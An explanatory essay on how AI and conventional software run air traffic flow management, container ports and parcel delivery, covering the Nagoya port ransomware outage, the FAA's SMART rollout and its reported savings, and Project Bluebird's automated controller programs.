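# AI in air traffic, shipping and delivery systems, and society's dependence on them

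## What are these systems, and what does it mean to depend on one that nobody sees?

Air traffic management, shipping and parcel delivery all depend on software. Programs match the number of flights to the capacity of the airspace, track containers through ports, place stock in warehouses and plan routes for delivery vans. Most of this code follows rules that programmers wrote. A growing part is artificial intelligence (AI), which in transport mostly means programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. Passengers and customers rarely deal with these programs directly, but a flight can be cancelled or a delivery missed when one stops working.

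### One parcel

Suppose a household in the United States goes online and orders a desk lamp made in a factory in Asia. The first program involved runs before anyone buys the lamp. Retailers try to keep goods close to likely buyers, and in June 2025 Amazon announced a model that predicts which products customers will want, where and when.

The factory packs the lamp into a container, which a truck takes to a port. There, software called a terminal operating system gives each container a place in the stacks and picks the machine that moves it. According to *Towards a Digital Twin Modeling Method for Container Terminal Port* (2025), the terminal identifies and registers the container on arrival, an internal vehicle carries it to a storage block, and a stacking crane puts it down at a set row, bay and tier. Each step needs a decision about routes, vehicles or the order in which the cranes work.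 The shipping line's planning software then assigns the container a position on the ship.

At the destination, the process runs in reverse, with the addition of customs checks. Some customs authorities use machine learning to choose which containers to inspect. After clearing customs, the lamp goes to a warehouse. Amazon says it has deployed more than a million robots across over 300 facilities, and that an AI model called DeepFleet will coordinate their movement and improve their travel time by 10%.

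A van covers the last stretch. UPS uses a program called ORION to work out the order of a driver's stops, and Amazon has a generative AI mapping tool called Wellspring that may help locate the front door. The customer sees a delivery date and a box, but not the software. Amazon said in a statement carried by Retail Insight Network that its new systems "work behind the scenes".

### Control and flow

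An urgent lamp would travel by air, where two different services handle the flight. People often call both of them "air traffic control".

Air traffic control proper means giving instructions to individual aircraft so that they stay safely apart. Controllers employed by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) do this mostly by radio. The FAA order they work under, *Chapter 2. General Control*, states that the system's primary purpose is to prevent collisions, and it requires controllers to put separation and safety alerts first. They provide other services as workload and the limits of radar allow.

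Flow management happens earlier and deals with numbers of flights. It aims to balance demand with capacity, according to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*. Suppose fog cuts an airport from sixty landings an hour to thirty. Planners at the FAA's national command centre can start a ground delay program, which assigns arrival slots, in this case one every two minutes. A two-hour flight with a 15:00 slot leaves at 13:00, even if it is ready sooner. The aircraft waits at the gate, where it burns little fuel, and controllers at the foggy airport don't face more aircraft than they can land.

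A ground stop is a blunter measure that holds every departing aircraft that meets some criterion, such as all flights to San Francisco, until whoever ordered the stop approves their release. It overrides every other flow measure and usually comes with little or no warning, so the FAA wants its staff to consider alternatives first.

Losing radar is more urgent than losing a flow management tool, because aircraft in the air need instructions from a controller within minutes. When a flow management tool fails, controllers can still direct those aircraft, and most of the disruption affects people waiting to depart. SMART, the FAA's AI-supported tool, is used for flow management.

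### Rules, search and training

The departure time in the fog example comes from conventional software, which follows explicitly programmed rules. The rule here is a single line that subtracts the expected flying time from the arrival slot. Anyone with the two numbers can check the answer by hand. Much of the code that runs transport is longer but works the same way.

ORION is an optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan under stated goals and limits. It cannot try every route, because even twenty stops can go in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, describe ORION as a metaheuristic system, meaning it uses shortcuts to find a very good route without proving that no better one exists. It produced a route every day for each of 55,000 US drivers. Besides keeping routes short, it had to keep them reasonably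 consistent from one day to the next. UPS has since added a version that recalculates routes during the day as traffic and orders change. An optimiser can include learned parts but does not need them.

DeepFleet is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes models that Amazon Robotics trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. The engineers compared how well four designs made predictions. One design uses the neighbourhood around a single robot, for example, while another treats the whole warehouse floor as an image. The engineers chose the designs and the training data but wrote no rule about what happens when several robots converge on the same aisle, so anything the models learned about that came from the data.

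Any of the three kinds of software can do the same job. In *Toward Reducing Unproductive Container Moves*, Villalobos, Sobrino and colleagues (2026) studied how a Mexican container terminal stacks its imports. Up to 75% of all handling moves there were unproductive, and in most of these a crane was shifting containers to reach one underneath. A terminal can try to reduce such moves with fixed stacking rules or with an optimiser, but traditional optimisers assume that the order of departure is known. In practice it isn't, because some importers collect late and some containers first need handling for a customs broker's checks. The researchers therefore trained models on past operations to predict, before a ship unloads, which containers will need that handling and how long each will stay. Over several test periods, the models beat the terminal's existing rules in both precision (the share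 of flagged containers that really needed handling) and recall (the share of containers needing handling that the model flagged).

These predictions are meant for human yard planners and would be used alongside a conventional database. Most real systems are mixtures like this one. Whether a failure "involved AI" therefore depends on which part failed, not just on whether the system contains a learned model.

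### Why nobody sees them

The standard account of why people overlook such systems comes from a study of laboratory software. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, followed an attempt to build a shared digital library for about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny worm. They came to doubt that infrastructure is a kind of object, and concluded that the useful question is "when" something is infrastructure, and for whom. A cook, for example, takes for granted the same water pipes that a plumber works on.

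They gave infrastructure eight features. It is built into other structures and technologies, and people can use it without setting it up again for each task. It reaches beyond a single place or event. Newcomers to a community have to learn it, and then they take it for granted. Infrastructure and working habits shape each other. It embodies standards, and it builds on existing systems, as when optical fibre was laid along old railway lines. The last feature, and the one people quote, is that it becomes visible when it breaks.

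A terminal operating system fits this list well, and the yard planner and maintenance engineer are counterparts to the plumber. Their work also points to a weakness in the breakdown idea. *Now You See It* (2021) questions how much people learn from failures. It contrasts the view that a technology's function comes from its original design with the view that people sustain it through constant maintenance and repair, whether or not anything has broken. A passenger stuck at a gate learns that a flight planning system exists, but the passenger, and even the airline, may not learn how it works.

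Even people who notice a system may be unable to understand it. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of this opacity in classifiers such as spam filters, and the distinctions also apply to transport.

The first source is secrecy. Companies and public bodies withhold their methods for commercial advantage or security. Even in the collaboration at the Mexican terminal, Villalobos and colleagues left out which calendar years their data covered, at the terminal's request. The second source is a lack of technical knowledge. Most people can't read code, so publishing it would not help them much. Both sources apply to conventional software as much as to AI, and independent audits and training are familiar but partial remedies.

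Burrell's third source of opacity is specific to learned systems. The training code may be short and clear, and a patient person could look through samples of the data, but the model's behaviour comes from how the two interact across a very large number of adjusted values. An auditor with full access to DeepFleet could read every value and still be unable to say why the model predicts that a particular robot will turn left. This opacity remains even after disclosure, which makes it a further problem on top of the older one of unnoticed infrastructure.

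### Measuring dependence

Dependence here means relying on a system that nobody can replace at the needed scale before harm begins. People can use a system every day without depending on it in this sense. One can roughly measure dependence by asking what is lost when the system stops, what could do its work instead, and how long the replacement takes.

For goods the three combine into a simple estimate. If a terminal normally moves *D* containers a day, its fallback (the manual or simpler way of working) can carry a fraction *f* of them, and the main system is out for *T* days, the backlog is

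*D* × (1 − *f*) × *T*.

A good fallback and a quick repair both reduce the backlog. Whether the backlog hurts customers depends on how much slack they have. A shop with a month's supply of lamps may not notice a three-day stoppage that halts a factory reliant on daily deliveries. Dependence is therefore a relation between a user and a system. Star and Ruhleder describe infrastructure in much the same way.

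One terminal operating system served five container terminals at the port of Nagoya in Japan. At about 06:30 on 4 July 2023, staff found that it had stopped. An hour later, one of the system's printers printed a ransom note. Attackers had used ransomware, malicious software that encrypts data so that its owner cannot use it. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, convened an expert committee, whose final report is *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会 取りまとめ* (roughly, "Summary of the Committee on Information Security Measures at Container Terminals").

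The attack first stopped containers from moving in and out of the port's terminals. The committee estimated that this affected about 20,000 containers. The attack also disrupted the schedules of 37 ships, with delays of up to about a day. Press reports said that four Toyota sites had halted work.

Crews kept loading and unloading ships using printed worksheets, and reportedly no ship skipped the port, but landside traffic had no substitute, so its *f* was close to zero. MLIT says the paper method worked only because some staff had done the job before the port computerised it, and records the view that preparing to do everything by hand would be unrealistic. The port had a continuity plan for natural disasters but none for the loss of its system.

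Recovery took around two and a half days. Technicians had all eight physical servers back by 02:00 on the second day and the 45 virtual ones by noon. Then a scan found malicious software in the restored copies, and removing it took until the next morning. After that, a link between two parts of the system failed, and staff had to check the records against the containers in the yard. The first terminal reopened about 56 hours after the failure and the last about 60. The infected backups came close to a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup.

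The committee's comparison of two port systems shows how the definition separates dependence from importance. Port authorities use software to process the paperwork for arriving ships. It handles one record per ship, few enough that clerks with a decent plan can do the work by hand. A terminal operating system handles a record for every container. Both systems are essential to a port, but only the terminal operating system creates much dependence.

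The Nagoya attack also suggests that a breakdown does not always make a system fully visible. Everyone in the port now knew that the system existed, but the attack had encrypted the server logs along with everything else, so investigators could not establish how the attackers had got in. They thought a remote maintenance connection was the most likely route.

### Evidence from failures without AI

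The committee's account of Nagoya describes no learned system, and most recorded transport outages did not involve one either. Faults in conventional software or networks, or attacks on them, caused the best-known outages, including the failure of Britain's flight planning system in August 2023 and the disruption from CrowdStrike's faulty security update in July 2024.

These cases are still a fair guide to what happens when an AI system goes down, and to how well people cope, because most of the harm in an outage comes from the system's place in the chain of operations. If a trained model had produced Nagoya's stacking plans, the same 20,000 containers would have been stuck, and the fallback would have been the same printed worksheets. Trained models also run on ordinary servers and networks, and go down when those do.

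This history, mostly of systems that stopped, is a much poorer guide to how often learned systems will fail, or in what way. By 07:30, Nagoya's staff knew their system was down and had a ransom note. A forecasting model that starts giving bad answers keeps running, so we can learn little from this history about how long people take to notice.

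## What does AI do in air traffic management, and what is still done by people?

In air traffic management, AI mainly forecasts traffic and suggests plans. People decide how to use the suggestions, and controllers still give pilots their instructions. This division of work roughly matches the one between flow management and air traffic control. In November 2026 the FAA extended its AI-supported planning tool, SMART, to the whole United States, but programs that choose instructions for individual aircraft are still limited to simulators and prototypes.

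According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), no existing system automates a controller's decisions, despite more than fifty years of research. The tools in control rooms predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts between aircraft, and the controller then decides what to do.

### From 200 data streams to a changed flight

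SMART is a cloud-based tool for planning traffic before aircraft depart. According to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's contract announcement, the agency kept weather, airport capacity and other data in separate systems, and staff often had to work across many screens and spreadsheets. They tended to react to bottlenecks instead of predicting them.

SMART takes in about 200 streams of data. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, lists weather conditions, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing among them. Staffing matters because airspace with too few controllers on duty can handle fewer aircraft, even in perfect weather.

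SMART uses these data to predict where traffic will exceed the capacity of the airspace or an airport, and then recommends changes. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica, mentions new schedules, better routes and a different order of arrival.

Better prediction could let planners close less airspace during storms. The FAA currently blocks off large rectangles of airspace around bad weather, according to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026). Storms are irregular and move quickly, and they often leave gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. With a forecast of how a storm will affect traffic over the next few hours, planners could send flights through those gaps.

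Before a recommendation affects a flight, FAA specialists at one office in Washington check it and forward it to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends it to the facilities that would carry it out, where staff accept or refuse it. Ryan says local management makes this last decision, while according to the Ars Technica report, local controllers do. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads Air Space Intelligence, the company behind SMART, has said that the tool is for traffic managers, the staff who plan flows of aircraft. In every account, a person can refuse the recommendation, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

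It is harder to say how much of SMART is a learned system. The FAA says in its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, that SMART uses AI to predict traffic flows and identify conflicts, but it does not specify which parts learned from data. A trained model is well suited to forecasting traffic and an optimiser to choosing among routes, so SMART may well contain both.

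House Democrats, who asked for a federal audit of SMART in October 2026, raised the possibility that it might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. Hallucination usually refers to language models producing fluent falsehoods, and neither the fact sheet nor the June announcement mentions a language model, so that worry may not apply. A forecasting model can still be badly wrong by predicting too much or too little traffic, and the specialists in Washington would have to notice the error.

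### Months ahead or hours ahead?

Press accounts differ widely on how far ahead SMART would predict. Daleo, in *FAA Reportedly Snubs Palantir, Thales for AI-Based Air Traffic Management*, described a platform that could predict conditions months ahead so that airlines could plan for demand. The summary above the article called long-term planning the platform's only purpose. Ortutay and Funk described a tool that helps flights get around storms, which nobody can forecast months in advance. Frank Matus, a director at Thales, which was then competing for the contract, gave the widest range. He said in FLYING's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026) that the FAA wanted predictions from six months to hours before a flight.

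Matus's version fits the FAA's own documents best. In June the FAA spoke of dealing with delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance", while its fact sheet describes forecasts that SMART updates throughout the day. Six months ahead, a planner can't know the weather but can see that airlines have scheduled more departures for eight in the morning than an airport can handle, and can ask them to spread out. On the day itself, the problems are storms, closed runways and missing staff, and the remedies are new routes and departure times. The savings that the FAA reported in November came from rerouted flights, so they are evidence about this same-day work and very little evidence about planning months ahead.

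Some of the confusion about SMART's purpose comes from the way the FAA bought it. The agency's June headline called the purchase "Air Traffic Control Software", although SMART does flow management. The contract also covers Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will become the command centre's main software. SMART is an enhancement within FMDS. The FAA says FMDS will also use predictive models to reroute flights around severe weather, so an outsider may find it hard to tell which of the two produced a particular reroute.

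### An overloaded sector

An example shows why the FAA wants to find congestion early. Controllers divide airspace into sectors, and one controller or a small team looks after each one. Suppose a sector can handle 40 aircraft an hour. Airlines have planned 52 flights through it between 14:00 and 15:00, and 20 in the following hour. For simplicity, assume the flights arrive evenly within each hour.

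One option is to make the extra flights wait. During the first hour 52 flights want to enter and only 40 can, so a queue builds up and reaches 12 aircraft by 15:00. After that, 20 flights an hour join the queue while 40 an hour leave it. The queue shrinks by 20 an hour and disappears after another 0.6 hours, at 15:36. Plotted against time, its length forms a triangle 12 aircraft high and 1.6 hours wide, and the area of the triangle is the total waiting time:

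½ × 12 × 1.6 = 9.6 aircraft-hours.

The delay affects 64 flights, including the 12 that turn up between 15:00 and 15:36. The average wait is nine minutes, and the longest is 18.

The other option is to send 12 flights around the sector. If each detour adds ten minutes, the total delay is 120 minutes, or 2 aircraft-hours, and the remaining 40 flights go through without waiting. Rerouting adds less total delay than holding as long as the average detour is under 48 minutes.

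Besides taking time, the detours burn fuel for two extra hours of flying. An airline might therefore prefer a short wait on the ground to a long detour, even when the detour gets everyone to their destinations sooner.

The choice also depends on the forecast. Suppose that only 44 flights turn up. Holding them would have caused 2.4 aircraft-hours of delay, so a planner who had already moved 12 flights would have added 2 aircraft-hours of detours to avoid 2.4 of holding. Moving four would have been enough, and would have added only 40 minutes. If 40 or fewer turn up, none of the detours were needed. Planners can wait for a better forecast, but some of the flights will have taken off by then, leaving planners with fewer options.

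Rerouting flights around one crowded sector can overload another. If a neighboring sector has a limit of 40 flights and already expects 35, another 12 will put it seven over. Someone has to check each change against every sector the flight will cross, and repeat the check when other flights change. A computer does this much faster than a person with several screens and a spreadsheet.

Opening a route through a gap in a storm adds capacity instead. If the route raised the first sector's limit from 40 to 46 aircraft an hour, the queue would peak at six aircraft and clear in about 14 minutes. Total waiting would drop from 9.6 to about 3.7 aircraft-hours without any detours. When a sector is only slightly over its limit, small gains in capacity greatly reduce waiting, so the weather forecasts may be as valuable as the new routes.

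### The rollout and the FAA's figures

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy confirmed in April 2026 that three companies were competing to build SMART. Futurism, citing Bloomberg, identified them as Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence. On 22 June the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence, a startup that already had a predictive system called Flyways. According to Daleo, the company claims that Flyways manages more than 40% of US air traffic.

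The contract runs for 12 years and is worth about $875 million, or roughly $73 million a year. The money pays for both SMART and FMDS, as MeriTalk and the FAA's announcement make clear, although some news reports give the full sum as the price of SMART alone.

In June, FAA adviser Steve Fulton called the first version of SMART a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). On 21 September the FAA began using SMART in the airspace around the three main airports serving Washington. It later added the en route centres, which handle aircraft travelling between airports, in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. On 10 November it extended SMART to all 22 en route centres.

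That was fifty days after the launch. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA in writing to suspend the rollout and explain a planned 90-day evaluation, which would have run until 20 December if counted from the launch. Ryan notes that the FAA's November announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The controllers' union said the agency had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). A nationwide ground stop followed on 13 November, but officials say it was unrelated to SMART.

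The FAA bases its case for the expansion on 180 flights that SMART helped to reroute. They saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. If the figures cover the whole period from the launch to 10 November, SMART helped fewer than four of the tens of thousands of flights in the US each day.

It is unclear which airspace the figures cover. Ortutay and Funk attribute all 180 reroutes to the initial test around Washington, while Ryan counts them from the September launch without saying where they happened. The FAA's most striking example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that took 42 minutes less than it otherwise would have. That route is far from Washington, so the flight presumably took place after the FAA extended SMART to Florida.

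A bigger problem is that the figures have no comparison group. Saying that a flight saved ten minutes requires an estimate of how long it would have taken on a route it never flew. Traffic managers were rerouting flights long before SMART, and controllers often give pilots shortcuts, so some of the 180 flights would have saved time anyway. If the usual methods would have saved a flight six of the ten minutes, SMART contributed the other four.

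The 180 flights are also a selected group, the ones for which staff accepted a new route. The average alone does not show how many recommendations staff rejected, or how many of those were bad.

The FAA's average may not measure the right thing, because it counts only the time that rerouted flights save or lose. In the overloaded sector above, each of the 12 rerouted flights lost ten minutes, and other flights no longer had to queue as a result. The FAA's measure would show only an average loss of ten minutes, which would look like a failure. Conversely, a shortcut that saves one flight ten minutes can push another sector over its limit and delay twenty other flights, but the figures would include only the ten minutes saved.

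A trial could answer most of these questions. The FAA could run SMART every day but pass on its recommendations only on randomly chosen days, then compare delay and fuel use across all flights. During the gradual rollout, it could have run a weaker test by comparing centres that had SMART with those that did not. Every centre has had SMART since 10 November, so the FAA would now have to withhold the tool on some days to learn what it contributes.

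SMART may still work. Planning with better forecasts ought to reduce delays, and the sector example suggests that the gains could be large. But the published figures are compatible with a large effect, a small one or, once other flights are counted, none.

### Hawk and Falcon take the trainees' course

Automating the control of individual aircraft would be a much bigger step, but there is demand for help. The US controllers' union, which represents about 14,000 controllers, including roughly 3,000 trainees, has warned of a shortage for more than a decade.

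The most informative public tests come from Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider. Carvell and colleagues used the project's simulator of UK airspace, BluebirdDT, to put two programs through an adapted version of the first course NATS gives trainee controllers. They argue that earlier research made little progress partly because academics had simplified the task until it no longer resembled the job.

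Human trainees spend five months on this course. Besides classroom lessons they do about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, where they speak by radio to people playing the pilots. Instructors grade six areas of competence. The researchers kept four of them for the programs:

- safety, which means keeping aircraft apart by at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and making sure that they stay apart;
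- controlling, or the skilful use of headings, climbs and descents;
- planning ahead for traffic that has yet to arrive;
- coordination, which means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height and place.

The tests left out communication and human factors. The programs sent their instructions through a software interface, so the tests did not measure whether a program could understand a pilot over a noisy radio.

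Hawk and Falcon were both built without machine learning. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and studying training materials. One set of rules covers safety and conflicts, and another is meant to shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising heights. Falcon is an optimiser that represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and heights, then adjusts them repeatedly, looking for a safe, efficient plan that ends in the right place.

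Each assessment consisted of three thirty-minute simulated runs, taken from exercises that NATS keeps hidden from trainees before their exam. An instructor watched the program and wrote a report on each run, with grades on a four-point scale. A separate assessor then read the reports and judged each competence satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor can overlook a small isolated error but not a pattern of them.

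Such grades are only useful if instructors agree. To check this, Carvell and colleagues collected 19 scenarios, some with human trainees in control and some with programs, and had at least seven instructors score each one independently. They measured how similarly each pair of instructors ranked the same performances using Spearman's rho, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.59. A second measure of agreement, Kendall's W, was 0.64. Both were far above what the researchers got when they shuffled the scores at random. Instructors marked programs about as consistently as they marked people.

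The agreement seems moderate, with a rho of 0.59, though the researchers call it strong. The instructors clearly saw many of the same strengths and faults, but a different instructor could easily have graded a particular run differently.

The table shows which competences the assessor judged satisfactory overall.

| Program and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
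| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well at coordination in January because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit height. It scored lower than Hawk for controlling because it searched for highly optimised paths, while an instructor expects orderly, repeatable technique.

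Hawk improved because its developers rewrote its rules. In January the assessor had found three cases of aircraft missing their exit heights, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. Hawk's short-term plans also seemed not to account for the wider picture. The new rules were written so that Hawk would detect conflicts earlier, move aircraft into position in advance and give more weight to exit heights. By August every aircraft left at the agreed height. Explicit rules have the advantage that a developer who reads a criticism can find the rule responsible and change it.

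The August result still calls for some caution. It rests on ninety minutes of simulated traffic. The paper also appears to describe a single set of three test exercises. If so, Hawk's developers had read detailed comments on those exercises before the second attempt. A trainee who passes this course is also still far from getting a licence. The tests also don't show the limits of AI in general, since they took place in 2025 and involved no trained model.

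### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

Hawk and Falcon failed on safety because the assessor judged that they had not *ensured* separation between aircraft, although neither let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance in the runs that the assessor's comments describe. For Hawk, the assessor listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet. The pilot of a second, at 28,000 feet on a crossing path, wants to climb to 32,000. A program calculates that if the second aircraft starts climbing now, it will pass eight miles behind the first. The required separation is five miles, so the program approves the climb. If everything goes to plan, the two aircraft stay separated.

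A well-trained controller would first clear the second aircraft only to 29,000 feet. If the pilot responds late, the wind changes or the radio fails, the aircraft still levels off safely, 1,000 feet below the other. Once the two have passed, the controller approves the rest of the climb. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft safe even if no further instruction follows.

Both methods produce the same result on most days, so counting how often aircraft came too close does not measure the difference between them. A program could run for thousands of simulated hours without a violation and still depend on pilots responding promptly every time. The instructors could see this dependence because they considered what would have happened if something had gone wrong. This is probably the strongest argument for having experts judge these programs, despite the limits of their grading.

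Ensuring separation between aircraft is harder than predicting two flight paths and checking the distance between them, which is simple geometry. It also requires considering all the reasonable ways the prediction could be wrong.

### Mallard simulates before it acts

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, another Project Bluebird program, which is intended to reproduce this habit. Mallard is a rule-based planner that tests every manoeuvre in a simulator before issuing it.

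Mallard is designed for a simplified airspace in which aircraft would follow fixed routes by satellite navigation, with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. It only has to choose lanes, heights and speeds. The two outer lanes are 7 miles apart, and the navigation standard keeps each aircraft within a mile of its lane, so aircraft in opposite outer lanes stay at least 5 miles apart, which is the required minimum. Controllers today can turn an aircraft in almost any direction. Even in steps of 5 degrees there are 72 headings, and with 20 available heights that makes 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about two million for a pair.

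Mallard repeats the same cycle every few seconds. It takes the position of every aircraft in the sector, adds those due within 15 minutes, and draws up the most efficient plan for each, ignoring the others. It then simulates the next hour several times, with different winds and slow pilot responses. It also checks directly whether it has ensured separation by testing what would happen if the radio failed and every aircraft carried on for 15 minutes.

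If the simulation shows conflicts, Mallard deals with the earliest first. It classifies the conflict by whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending, by the angle at which they meet and by their relative speeds, which gives 36 types. For each type, it has a ranked list of solutions based on how expert controllers think.

If two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, Mallard might try moving each to the lane on its own left, which puts them 7 miles apart, and then simulate the whole sector again. One of them might then catch up with a third aircraft in its new lane. Mallard treats that as a new conflict and tries a solution, such as a change of height. If nothing on the list works, it undoes the lane change and tries the next solution to the original problem. It accepts the first complete plan that passes all the tests, even if a shorter route exists.

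Mallard ties its instructions to events instead of clock times. For example, an aircraft returns to the centre of its route after passing another aircraft, rather than at 14:23. The plan still works if a headwind delays the manoeuvre.

The published version of Mallard tries at most three successive fixes, because the number of combinations grows quickly. With six solutions to try for each conflict, three fixes already give 216 combinations. If traffic needs a fourth fix, the program uses a cautious fallback that separates aircraft by height. Kent and colleagues chose the limit of three during testing and say it could be higher.

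They also explain why they did not use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator and earns a numerical reward for good results. They accept that the method has handled large numbers of aircraft impressively. Their main objection is that nobody can easily explain or verify what the trained program has learned. Such programs also tend to issue a stream of tiny corrections to heading and speed, which would overload pilots who receive instructions by voice. Researchers often simplify the airspace to make the training work, so good results may not carry over to real traffic.

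The first objection is the strongest, because it concerns a kind of opacity that remains even when everyone can inspect the program. With Mallard, by contrast, an investigator can trace an instruction to the conflict that triggered it and the rule that produced the solution. The other two objections are weaker, because researchers have already found a way to combine many small corrections into a single instruction, and Mallard also needs a simplified airspace.

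Because Mallard simulates each manoeuvre, it also depends on the accuracy of its simulator, BluebirdDT. If BluebirdDT miscalculates how quickly an aircraft climbs, Mallard can approve an unsafe plan even after testing it thoroughly. Carvell and colleagues compared BluebirdDT with the simulators at NATS's training college and found average horizontal errors of about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. Depending on the exercise, 92% to 100% of aircraft stayed within limits that instructors considered harmless. This is reassuring for the exam results, but the comparison was with other simulators, not with real flights.

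The evidence for Mallard itself is still limited. Its designers have walked UK controllers through its reasoning and found that it resembles the controllers' own, and the program has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. The team has not yet put it through the course that Hawk and Falcon took, but intends to.

### Eurocontrol's ARGOS and tools in other countries

Eurocontrol, which supports air traffic management across Europe, is developing a system called ARGOS. Carvell and colleagues, writing in early 2026, consider it the closest anyone has come to automating controllers' decisions. At that time, ARGOS was a prototype and not yet in operation. It relies on rules of thumb that its developers built in, rather than on machine learning.

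Ortutay and Funk report that Eurocontrol was testing an AI system by November 2026, but they do not name it. They mention it in a comparison with SMART, so it may be a planning tool and not ARGOS. They quote Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, as saying no other country has a working AI tool like SMART, though several manufacturers are building prototypes.

McCormick's statement is one specialist's view, and it covers only systems comparable to SMART. An air traffic service in Europe or Asia could already be using a trained model for a smaller job, such as predicting when aircraft will land.

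## What does AI do on ships and in ports?

Shipping uses AI much as air traffic management does, mainly to forecast and plan. Some programs suggest a ship's speed and route, and others predict how long a container will sit in a port. Some merchant ships already carry software that can steer around other vessels while the crew keeps watch, which goes further than the use of AI in air traffic control. Nearly all of these programs rely on ships' positions, which usually come from satellite signals. Interference has disrupted those signals for hundreds of ships a day at times in 2025 and 2026.

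### Choosing a speed and a route

The fuel a ship burns per day rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A container ship that burns 100 tonnes a day at 20 knots (nautical miles per hour) would take 10 days to travel 4,800 nautical miles and burn 1,000 tonnes. At 16 knots, which is 20% slower, the trip would take 12.5 days, but the ship would burn only about 51 tonnes a day (100 × 0.8³). The total would be 640 tonnes, or 36% less fuel.

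An owner with urgent cargo may still prefer to arrive early. But if no berth is free until day 12.5, a ship that hurries burns an extra 360 tonnes of fuel and then waits at anchor. A forecast of when the berth will be free is therefore valuable, especially if it comes early. If the captain learns of the delay only at the halfway point, after five days and 500 tonnes, the ship can slow to 13.3 knots and burn another 222 tonnes on the second half. That saves 278 tonnes, 82 fewer than if the captain had known at departure.

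A forecast can also predict that the berth will be ready later than it is. If the ship slows to 16 knots from the start and the captain learns halfway that the berth will be ready on day 10 after all, the ship would need to average almost 27 knots for the rest of the trip. Few container ships can go that fast, so it would probably miss its slot.

A ship heading into large waves needs more power to keep its speed, so a longer route through calmer water can burn less fuel. Voyage optimisation software typically splits the possible routes into short legs and uses forecasts of wind, waves and currents to estimate the time and fuel each leg would take at several speeds. It then searches for the combination of legs and speeds that uses the least fuel while arriving on time and avoiding dangerous seas.

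An optimiser searches for the route. Machine learning is most useful for estimating fuel use, because the builder's figures go out of date as marine growth builds up on the hull. A model trained on the ship's recent voyages can account for this. The captain can still reject the suggested route.

Claimed fuel savings, like the FAA's figures for SMART, depend on an estimate of how much fuel another route would have used, and that estimate may come from the same model that recommended the route taken.

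### Running a container terminal

A terminal operating system manages container stacking and helps planners choose a berth that is long and deep enough for each ship, preferably close to the containers the ship will collect. Machine learning predictions could help most with the stacking.

If a crane stacks four import containers without knowing which will leave first, it will have to move an average of about 1.9 of them out of the way at least once. The bottom container is never in the way, but the second has a one in two chance of being above a container that leaves earlier, the third two in three and the fourth three in four.

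Now suppose a trained model can predict only which two containers will leave this week and which two next week. If the crane puts this week's pair on top, the average falls to one, about half what it is with random stacking. The predictions of storage time at the Mexican terminal could therefore be useful without being exact. But if the model gets the two pairs the wrong way round, the average rises to 2.5, which is worse than stacking at random.

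At automated terminals, software also sends driverless vehicles between the ship and the stacks. A quay crane that unloads 30 containers an hour needs a vehicle every two minutes. Six vehicles can keep up if a round trip takes 12 minutes, but if congestion stretches the trip to 15 minutes, they can carry only 24 containers an hour. Adding vehicles may help or may worsen the congestion.

This may partly explain why automated terminals have had disappointing results. A 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that automation reduced operating costs but lowered productivity by 7% to 15%. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Both findings predate the newest systems. They also concern automation as a whole, much of which runs on conventional software, so they are limited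 evidence of what learned predictions add.

Automation can also make it harder to keep working when computers fail. Nagoya's crews could use printed worksheets, which a driverless vehicle can't follow. Maersk terminals also stopped in 2017, when malicious software shut down the company's computers.

### Ships that can steer themselves

The *Yara Birkeland*, a battery-powered Norwegian ship with room for about 120 containers, has carried fertiliser along a short coastal route since 2022. Its owner wants it to leave the quay, sail and dock without a crew, under supervision from shore. It entered service with people on board so engineers could test the autonomous systems on ordinary trips.

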